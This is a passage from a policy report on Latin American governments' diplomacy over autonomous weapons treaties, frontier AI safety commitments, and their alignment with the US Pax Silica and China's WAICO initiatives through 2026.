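Stop Killer Robots lists Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Guatemala, Honduras and Mexico as sponsors of one of the first two resolutions, but not Argentina, Brazil or Chile. For 2025, the UN's catalogue adds Colombia, Guatemala, Mexico, Nicaragua and Venezuela as late sponsors. It also lists Russia, which opposes the proposed treaty, so the entry may contain a mistake.

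### Five governments

Costa Rica has done the most to organise the region. In its reply to the Secretary-General, it describes itself as a neutral country and an "unarmed democracy". It wants a complete ban on autonomous weapons whose critical functions lack meaningful human control, including functions that people cannot predict, explain or trace. It also warns that drug traffickers could use such weapons to protect shipments, control territory and attack the police. Costa Rica asked for a negotiating mandate "within the framework of the United Nations", which would allow talks in the General Assembly.

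**Mexico** sponsored the Assembly's resolutions, and at Belén it welcomed the possibility of action in the Assembly or the UN Human Rights Council, according to Docherty and Wareham. In 2026 it was one of seven states that formally proposed negotiating a treaty under the Convention.

**Brazil** was less prominent at first. It did not join the draft protocol, and it sent no reply of its own in time for the Secretary-General's 2024 report, where it appears only under the Ibero-American text. It has since taken a leading role through the joint statement of 2025 and the proposal of 2026. Lula also raised autonomous weapons at the New Delhi summit.

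**Chile** joined the draft protocol after the original sponsors. Along with Costa Rica and Peru, it also supported the chair's summary of a conference that Austria held in April 2024. In that summary, Austria's government called for an international legal instrument and described the present as an "Oppenheimer moment", after the physicist who led the development of the first atomic bomb. Chile took both steps under Boric. No statement by the Kast government on the subject has been found.

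**Argentina's** position is the hardest to classify. Fernández's government was one of the first sponsors of the draft protocol. Milei's government, five months into office, still mentioned that draft as the country's own work when it replied to the Secretary-General in May 2024. It also recognised "serious risks" and supported meaningful human control over a weapon's critical functions.

But Argentina also asks in its reply for a balance between defence needs and humanitarian protection. It says that no measure should limit a state's right to develop, acquire or use autonomous technologies, and that regulation should also include non-binding tools such as codes of conduct. Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report* (2024) lists Argentina as a supporter of a binding treaty. This seems to overstate Argentina's position, because it never directly asks for such a treaty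 in the reply.

Argentina also did not sign a joint reply that 14 states sent that month in support of the draft protocol. Uruguay did not sign it either, but it joined Brazil's statement the following year, and Argentina did not. In December 2025, Argentina voted with the United States and Israel against a separate resolution on nuclear proliferation in the Middle East, according to the United Nations. These facts suggest that Milei's government has moved away from the regional position, although it does not seem to have renounced the Belén Communiqué.

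### Geneva, 2026

The expert group had a three-year mandate, ending in 2026, to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus. It began that final year with GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The group met in March and again from late August, under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch.

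On 4 September they adopted their report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript. The report contains the elements of an instrument but leaves open whether it should be a treaty. The region now had agreed wording on the substance, though some governments accepted it only on conditions. Türkiye, for instance, said that references to human control created no new legal standards and that the text should not become the basis for a binding instrument, according to the United Nations.

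The decision on a treaty then fell to the Convention's Review Conference in November. Before the conference, Brazil, Mexico and Panama joined Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand in proposing formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a relatively short time. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

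The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise that gives the expert group two more years to develop an instrument. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that the path to a binding instrument "is still open". She called the agreement a significant achievement, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

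The result was closer to a defeat for the Latin American governments that had asked for a treaty. They gained a mandate to develop an instrument, which goes further than the earlier mandate to draft elements of one. But Guterres had wanted a treaty concluded by 2026, and the Belén delegates had called for urgent negotiations nearly four years earlier. The next decision will also require consensus, so the states that blocked a treaty in November can do so again in 2028.

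The outcome will probably also revive the disagreement over which forum to use. Costa Rica and Mexico have for years been open to working outside the Convention, while Argentina preferred to stay inside it. The region's governments agreed on their goal at Belén partly by leaving this question open.

### No place at the AI summits

The Paris statement of February 2025 covered only civilian uses of AI, and its signatories noted that the earlier summits had taken the same approach. A government could therefore raise autonomous weapons in a speech, but it had little chance of adding a call for a treaty to the declaration. When ministers discussed weapons at Seoul in 2024, they addressed only the danger that a frontier model might help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological ones.

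The same restriction applies to much of the UN's work on AI, including the two 2024 resolutions, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. So Latin American governments' silence on autonomous weapons in that work does not mean they had lost interest in a treaty.

Governments discuss military AI at a separate series of summits, which met in The Hague in February 2023, in Seoul in September 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. At the first, a week before the Belén meeting, the hosts issued a "call to action" on responsible use. It warns that adopting military AI too early may cause accidental harm, but also that adopting it too late may bring a "military disadvantage". On the same day, the United States proposed its own declaration of non-binding best practices.

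Docherty and Wareham criticise both texts because neither calls for new law, and they argue that voluntary measures let governments appear to act while they develop the weapons. Some governments told the Secretary-General that voluntary measures are useful until a treaty exists. The two views are compatible as long as governments keep working on the treaty.

The Netherlands counted 57 endorsements of The Hague's call to action. Docherty and Wareham do not name the countries, and no available source shows which Latin American governments endorsed the texts from The Hague, Seoul or A Coruña. This gap matters because a government could easily have supported both the Belén text and The Hague's call for responsible use without giving up on a ban.

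Since 2024 the First Committee has also considered military AI more broadly. In November 2025 it approved a general resolution on the subject by 166 votes to 5, and another on AI in nuclear command and control by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The second vote suggests that support falls when a resolution covers the nuclear powers' arsenals.

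### Why ask for binding law here and not on frontier AI?

The region's governments want a treaty to keep weapons under human control. But only a few of them have asked for binding rules on frontier AI models, and most have never publicly discussed the possibility that people might lose control of one.

The sponsors of the draft protocol want tests, predictable behaviour and a way to switch a system off, and researchers concerned about frontier AI ask for much the same. Costa Rica would ban weapons whose functions people cannot predict or explain. That rule would be extremely strict if applied to civilian models, since the Bletchley signatories accepted that nobody fully understood what the most capable models could do.

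It is reasonable and consistent for a government to require more predictability from a machine that kills people than from one that writes text. Weapons are also meant to do harm, so the case for limiting them does not depend on disputed forecasts of what they might become.

One explanation is the region's disarmament tradition. Under the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which now has 33 member countries, Latin America became the first region to declare itself free of nuclear weapons. In 2010, Central America became the first region declared free of anti-personnel mines. Stop Killer Robots' booklet *Los riesgos de las armas autónomas* (2020) cites both as reasons for the region to lead on autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC, its president told the delegates in Costa Rica in 2023 that many of them had helped to create the treaties on nuclear weapons and the arms trade, and to protect the ban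 on cluster munitions from weaker standards.

This tradition gave foreign ministries the right specialists and a method they trusted. The Belén delegates recalled the region's 2014 declaration that it was a "Zone of Peace". The tradition better explains why governments asked for a treaty than why they limited it to weapons, since diplomats used to banning dangerous technology could also have asked for a ban on certain kinds of AI model. Guatemala came close to this in the Security Council, where it suggested red lines.

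Autonomous weapons may also seem more real to governments than loss of control over a frontier model, which was still a hypothetical danger at the time of the Bletchley summit. Armed forces already use weapons with autonomous functions, including in Ukraine, and voters would easily understand Costa Rica's concern about drug traffickers.

Supporters of the treaty, however, think states should be able to act before they can see the harm. The ICRC (2026) points out that states banned blinding lasers before armies used them widely, and it asks them to do the same for autonomous weapons. A government that accepts this argument for weapons can't easily reject it for frontier models just because the worst harm has not happened, though it could still say that the evidence of danger is weaker for the models.

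The choice of forum is also part of the explanation, but it isn't enough on its own. Any Latin American government can speak and vote on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly, while most had no seat at Bletchley or at the leaders' session in Seoul. Yet all of them could take part in the Global Dialogue of July 2026, and those whose statements are known, in their own name or through the G77, still talked mainly about access and development.

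A ban would also mostly restrict other countries' armed forces, since none of the region's governments is known to rely heavily on autonomous weapons. This helps explain how Cuba and Paraguay could support the same text. If this were the only reason, though, the region's governments should also have found rules on frontier models attractive, since no leading developer of those models is Latin American.

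The difference probably comes from what governments hope to gain. They want their hospitals, schools and companies to use advanced AI, and many fear that safety rules could become a reason to deny them access. Few seem to want autonomous weapons. Argentina's reply to the Secretary-General supports this explanation. Even on weapons, Argentina warned against rules that would leave the benefits of new technologies to more advanced countries, and it became less clear about binding law at the same time.

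## Why the region's governments took different paths

Latin American governments agreed fairly easily that they wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons, but they have no common position on frontier AI. Of the 20 governments, only Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Ecuador and Guatemala are known to have endorsed or used language about severe harm from the most capable models. Three explanations for the differences seem plausible. Some governments may lack the specialists and laboratories needed for work on frontier AI safety, some may be following the United States or China, and some countries have changed governments since 2023.

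### Capacity

No Latin American government has a frontier AI developer to regulate or a laboratory to test frontier models, so a promise from any of them to test such models means little. None runs an AI safety institute or belongs to the international network of such institutes, even as an observer.

Latin America has been better represented in the scientific work. Governments nominated the expert panel that advised on the *International AI Safety Report*. The January 2025 edition lists André Carlos Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho of the University of São Paulo for Brazil, Raquel Pezoa Rivera of the Federico Santa María Technical University for Chile, and José Ramón López Portillo for Mexico. These are also the only three Latin American countries that signed at Bletchley or Seoul, so they probably had places on the panel more because they were already taking part in the summits than because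 they had the most expertise.

Some technical AI safety work happens in the region, but mostly without permanent institutions. The largest community is the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, with a couple of hundred members around the University of Buenos Aires. Its members have published on monitoring the reasoning of AI models and on making tests for chemical and biological dangers more robust. Much of this work comes from short research competitions and workshops, and no university in the region has a laboratory devoted to it. Two of the best-known training programmes, one founded by Brazilians and the other in Mexico City, have closed. Foreign philanthropy pays for most of what remains, so the work could end if one or two donors changed their minds.

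Researchers at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil have built MiJaBench, a set of hostile prompts in English and Portuguese designed to make a model produce harmful content about minority groups. They found that how often a model refuses can vary sharply with the group targeted. People in the region are well placed to do this kind of safety research because it depends on knowing the languages, though MiJaBench does not test for catastrophic harm.

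#### The proposal for a Brazilian institute

ITS Rio, a technology policy institute, wrote the most detailed plan for a Latin American safety institute, with support from CEBRI, a Brazilian foreign policy think tank. The plan proposes an AI Safety and Opportunities Institute, or AISO. The institute would advise but not regulate, adapt existing testing methods, and act as a "hub of hubs" connecting Brazilian researchers with each other and with safety institutes abroad. It would also support existing public bodies, such as the data protection authority and the metrology institute Inmetro, which recently opened its own AI centre.

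The proposal describes the first safety institutes as too narrow, which is why the name includes "opportunities". It cites a growing concern that talk of existential threats overstates the risks, and reports the criticism that reducing safety to such threats has drawn attention away from other parts of AI policy. An institute on this model could still test for dangerous capabilities. But it would have to divide its attention between testing and promoting the use of AI, and a small institute might find promotion more popular with ministers.

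Microsoft paid for part of the report, which is some reason to be cautious about a design with no regulatory powers. But the safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024 also lack these powers, so Brazil would not be unusually lenient with companies.

Independence may be a bigger difficulty. ITS Rio and CEBRI want neither the government nor companies to control the institute alone, because shared control would make it harder to capture and easier to trust. But they note that all the existing institutes are government bodies. An institute outside the government might have trouble representing Brazil in a network of government institutes.

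By mid-2026 the AISO was still a proposal, with no legal mandate or budget. Brazil had reportedly announced at the Paris summit that it would create a safety institute with an environmental focus, but that institute was not operating either. Brazil's AI bill, which the Senate has passed, goes further than most in the region by covering general-purpose models and systemic risk, but the version before the lower house in mid-2026 would not have created a safety institute.

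#### How much capacity explains

Part of the problem is that officials may not have a settled idea of what they are supposed to build. Maia Levy Daniel of the Trust and Safety Foundation said at a webinar that AI safety has no clear definition in Latin America and probably no perfect translation into Spanish (transcript, Brookings, *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety*, 2025). The Spanish word *seguridad* covers both safety and security. In the region's laws and strategies, she said, AI safety usually means minimising harm and protecting human rights. Most bills require risk or impact assessments but don't explain how to carry them out, and the companies that would have to comply mostly design their systems abroad. This may be one reason why Chilean ministers talked about ethics when they returned from summits on frontier safety.

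Limited capacity is a fairly good explanation for Chile's record after the Seoul summit. Chile had agreed to help define thresholds of severe risk, but had no public body that could do the work. It did have some technical resources. Its national AI centre, CENIA, coordinated LatamGPT, an open model trained on texts from the region in Spanish, Portuguese and indigenous languages, with computing power at the University of Tarapacá. No systematic safety evaluation of the model is known. Chile's experts were working on representation and sovereignty, so the lack of safety work was partly due to priorities.

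Capacity does not explain Guatemala's position, since its foreign minister proposed red lines even though the country has no testing body. Capacity also poorly explains the difference between Brazil and Chile, because Brazil has more AI researchers but only Chile signed the Seoul statement. Argentina has the region's largest community of safety researchers, yet its government has said nothing about frontier risk.

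Kenya's membership in the network of safety institutes shows that a country without a frontier developer can join if its government wants to and the other members agree.

*Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a Geneva Graduate Institute research project by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, surveyed and interviewed experts about what holds governments back. The experts named a lack of technical knowledge, legal authority, political priority and shared interests. Money and training would help with knowledge, but they would help less where a government does not regard severe risk as its problem.

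Capacity therefore seems to affect what governments do after signing a declaration more than whether they sign. Signing requires only a diplomat and approval from the capital, while testing a model requires specialists, computers and the cooperation of the company that made it.

### Ties to Washington and Beijing

In the summer of 2026, the United States and China each persuaded several Latin American governments to join a new AI initiative.

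Pax Silica, the American initiative, covers the supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Ten partners joined at its second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, including five from Latin America: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama. That brought the total to 24 signatories, according to Tanner and colleagues. The American government also plans to fund a system for verifying and speeding up shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals. The system would start as a pilot with Panama's ports and customs and could later extend to other members.

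This gives governments commercial reasons to join. Panama has a canal and ports, and Chile has minerals to sell. A government could want the business without sharing Washington's views on how to govern AI. At the summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a joint statement supporting a "pro-growth approach" to AI. Tanner and colleagues do not list the signatories, so some of the region's other governments may be among them.

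China's initiative, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), is an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*, names Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela among them. The only full list found, in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*, adds Nicaragua. Supercar Blondie covers cars and gadgets and is not an ideal source on a treaty, but its list matches Reuters' count of ten African and twelve Asian countries. Nicaragua is the only country on the list that is outside those two groups and not named by Reuters.

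More countries signed later, including the Caribbean state of Dominica on 30 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that there were 38 founding members by November. The 29 original signatories and the eight that Fudan University lists make 37, so one founding member is unaccounted for and could be from Latin America.

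The agreement tasks WAICO with promoting international cooperation on AI and its development in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). The safety wording is general, and the ministry's account contains nothing about severe harm from frontier models. Analysts see WAICO as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks such as the EU's AI Act, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Joining WAICO, like joining Pax Silica, is therefore poor evidence of a government's view on frontier risk.

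#### What the two memberships predict

If ties to a larger power decided a government's position on frontier AI, the members of each initiative should have similar records. They do not:

| Government | UN resolution on AI it sponsored in 2024 | Initiative joined in 2026 | Frontier-safety language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, Costa Rica | American | Pax Silica | None found |
| Chile | Both | Pax Silica | Endorsed at Bletchley and Seoul |
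| El Salvador | Neither | Pax Silica | None found |
| Panama | Chinese | Pax Silica | None found, though it asked for audits of large models |
| Brazil | Both | WAICO | Endorsed at Bletchley, and came close in a 2023 speech |
| Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Chinese | WAICO | None found |
| Mexico | Neither | Neither known | Endorsed at Seoul |
| Guatemala | American | Neither known | Proposed red lines in 2025 |
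| Ecuador | Both | Neither known | Raised the alignment problem in 2023 |

The other eight governments are not known to have joined Pax Silica or WAICO, or to have used frontier-safety language. Of the five that have used or endorsed that language, one is in Pax Silica, one is in WAICO and three are in neither.

The larger powers have also changed their positions. The United States signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts, which dealt with loss of control, and later opposed a role for the UN in governing AI. No Latin American government followed the United States in both accepting frontier-safety language in 2023 and voting against the UN's scientific panel in 2026.

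Argentina, whose foreign policy under Milei has been close to Washington's, best fits this explanation, but it did not join the United States and Paraguay in voting against the panel. Despite its vote, Paraguay is not among the Pax Silica members that Tanner and colleagues name.

El Salvador and Guatemala do not fit neatly among either the supporters or the opponents of American AI policy. El Salvador joined the US-led Pax Silica while helping to run the UN dialogue that American officials regarded as overreach. Guatemala sponsored only the American resolution but later suggested red lines that the Trump administration was unlikely to welcome.

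American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Celso Amorim, Lula's chief foreign policy adviser, has since drawn attention to control over the country's oil and gas, according to O Liberal's *Amorim diz que vídeo do governo Trump sobre domínio dos EUA*. Whatever influence Washington had in Venezuela, it did not prevent the country from signing the Chinese agreement six months after the capture.

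#### Amorim's argument for choosing neither side

Amorim, a former foreign minister, has made the fullest Brazilian case for joining neither camp, though in two separate appearances.

On 16 June 2026, Celso Amorim told a conference of European and South American officials and specialists that AI controlled by a few companies in a few countries could deepen inequality and undermine democracy. According to Agência Brasil's *Celso Amorim* (2026), he said that some AI companies already dominate whole sectors, even in developed countries, and that large technology firms refuse any regulation. He argued that states must therefore keep their power to regulate, which comes "from the vote of the people". He also argued that a country without digital protection cannot make its own decisions, because data now feeds AI models, guides strategy and allows large-scale surveillance. For example, he wanted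 Brazil to protect its public health system's database.

Amorim made the second part of the argument before a congressional committee on 12 August. According to O Liberal, he rejected "automatic alignments or exclusionary partnerships" and the division of the world into spheres of influence, and said that Brazil wanted to talk to all the powers. He was speaking about foreign policy in general, the day after the State Department published a video on American dominance in the hemisphere. But the reasoning applies easily to AI, because if the danger is dependence on a few suppliers, committing to one of them makes it worse.

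In the June speech, Amorim also said that AI's risks "seem greater than the opportunities", according to Brasil 247's *Celso Amorim defende regulação das big techs e alerta para riscos*. Lula is usually less pessimistic about AI. The dangers Amorim described were inequality, weaker democracy, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, which he said remove the sense of guilt about killing. In the published accounts, he did not mention AI systems escaping human control.

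The argument has a longer history in Brazilian diplomacy. In New Delhi in February 2026, the foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, recalled that one of his predecessors, João Augusto de Araújo Castro, had warned in the early 1970s of the "freezing of world power". Araújo Castro feared that international rules could make inequality permanent by keeping advanced technology in a few countries, according to Brasil 247's *Mauro Vieira defende soberania digital e governança global da IA*. A diplomat trained in this tradition would probably respond to any limit on frontier models by asking who would still be allowed to build them, which is a fair question but leaves open whether the models are dangerous.

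#### Has Brazil stayed out of both camps?

Brazil has been less balanced in practice than Amorim's principle implies. It became a founding member of WAICO but has not joined Pax Silica. Esther Dweck, its minister of management and innovation in public services, attended the signing in Shanghai, according to a photo caption in Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). In August, Lula announced a partnership with the Chinese companies Huawei and iFlytek to expand Brazil's supercomputing capacity and develop AI models in Portuguese, according to Forum Macao's *Brazil announces partnership with Chinese companies to develop artificial intelligence* (2026). Amorim met China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, in Beijing on 16 September. *Brasil e China reforçam cooperação em IA, minerais críticos e diálogo diplomático* (2026), published by the Russian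 state outlet Sputnik Brasil, presents AI as one of the areas in which the two countries strengthened cooperation.

Brazil's record at the AI summits matches China's. Both endorsed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts, and neither is listed on the Seoul ministers' statement. There is no evidence that they coordinated.

On the other side, Dweck's ministry agreed in November 2025 to cooperate with California on AI and digital technology for environmental sustainability (Government of California, *California Brazil Declaration of Intentions*, 2025). Brazil also buys heavily from American companies, and France included it as a partner country at the G7 summit of June 2026. A supporter of Amorim could add that WAICO does not require exclusive loyalty, since Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica.

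Brazil seems to want several suppliers rather than an equal distance from Washington and Beijing. A supercomputer from Huawei reduces Brazil's dependence on American technology but creates some dependence on Chinese technology.

Brazil's membership of WAICO is also in some tension with its position on the UN. In February, Vieira called the UN the most legitimate forum for AI governance, and Lula named WAICO, then a Chinese proposal, among the forums that could not replace it. Brazil joined five months later. Membership is compatible with Brazil's position if WAICO concentrates on practical cooperation and leaves rules to the UN. The agreement's reference to the UN Charter and Guterres' presence at the signing probably made it easier for Brazil to join.

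Brazil's membership is not yet complete. Its Congress has to approve treaties, and Bolsonaro's party has the largest bloc there. China was the first country to ratify the agreement, in November 2026.

### Elections

Argentina, Chile and Bolivia have all moved to the right since the Bletchley summit, but the questions before them have also changed, which makes it harder to tell how much the change of government affected their positions. In Chile, Boric's ministers faced texts on catastrophic harm in 2023 and 2024, while Kast's have faced a supply-chain initiative and a broad UN dialogue.

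In Argentina, Milei's government has been much less clear about binding law on autonomous weapons than Fernández's was. Milei has also been generally suspicious of UN agendas. The election therefore explains a good deal about Argentina's diplomacy, but very little about its approach to frontier AI, on which neither government is known to have taken a position.

Chile shows the clearest change in how a government talks about AI, from ethics under Boric to productivity, energy and minerals under Kast. Chile joined Pax Silica just over three months after Kast took office. Boric might have joined too, since the initiative began only in December 2025, near the end of his term, and his government had been willing to sponsor an American resolution and to accept computing partnerships with France. The two governments differ less on severe risk. Boric's ministers rarely discussed it in public, and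 Kast's government has neither repeated the earlier commitments nor rejected them.

The evidence is thinnest for Bolivia. Under the left-wing Luis Arce, it sponsored only the Chinese resolution and became a BRICS partner country. Rodrigo Paz, of the centre-right, succeeded Arce in November 2025. Bolivia has since endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and it does not appear among WAICO's original signatories.

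Of the other governments that had sponsored only the Chinese resolution, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela later joined WAICO, and Panama joined Pax Silica. Bolivia is not known to have joined either. It may have moved away from Beijing under Paz, or it may simply not have reached a decision. Bolivia also endorsed a declaration in New Delhi, but both Cuba and the United States accepted the same text, so the endorsement is almost no evidence of how the change of president affected Bolivia's position.

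The explanation fits Chile's tone and Argentina's attitude to the UN, but not Brazil's change of position. Lula's government accepted language about catastrophe at Bletchley and later oversaw G20 and BRICS texts that left the subject out, with no election in between. The choice of forum and the subjects Brazil wanted to promote explain the difference better.

Elections may matter more for what the region's governments can do together. In a June 2026 interview, shortly after elections in Peru and Colombia, Amorim said Brazil should be "pragmatic" as right-wing governments became more common in South America, according to Correio Braziliense's *'Tentativas de intervenção na eleições podem ter efeito contrário', diz Celso Amorim* (2026). Ebner and colleagues compare Latin America with the African Union, which has a common framework on AI, and conclude that political uncertainty, scarce resources,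 fragmented institutions and dependence on foreign technology companies make a binding regional agreement unlikely in the near future.

One proposal is to start with common definitions of AI risks and a shared system for reporting incidents. Governments could agree to both without revealing sensitive information or sharing their computing power. To agree on a common list of risks, each government would also have to decide whether to include loss of control.
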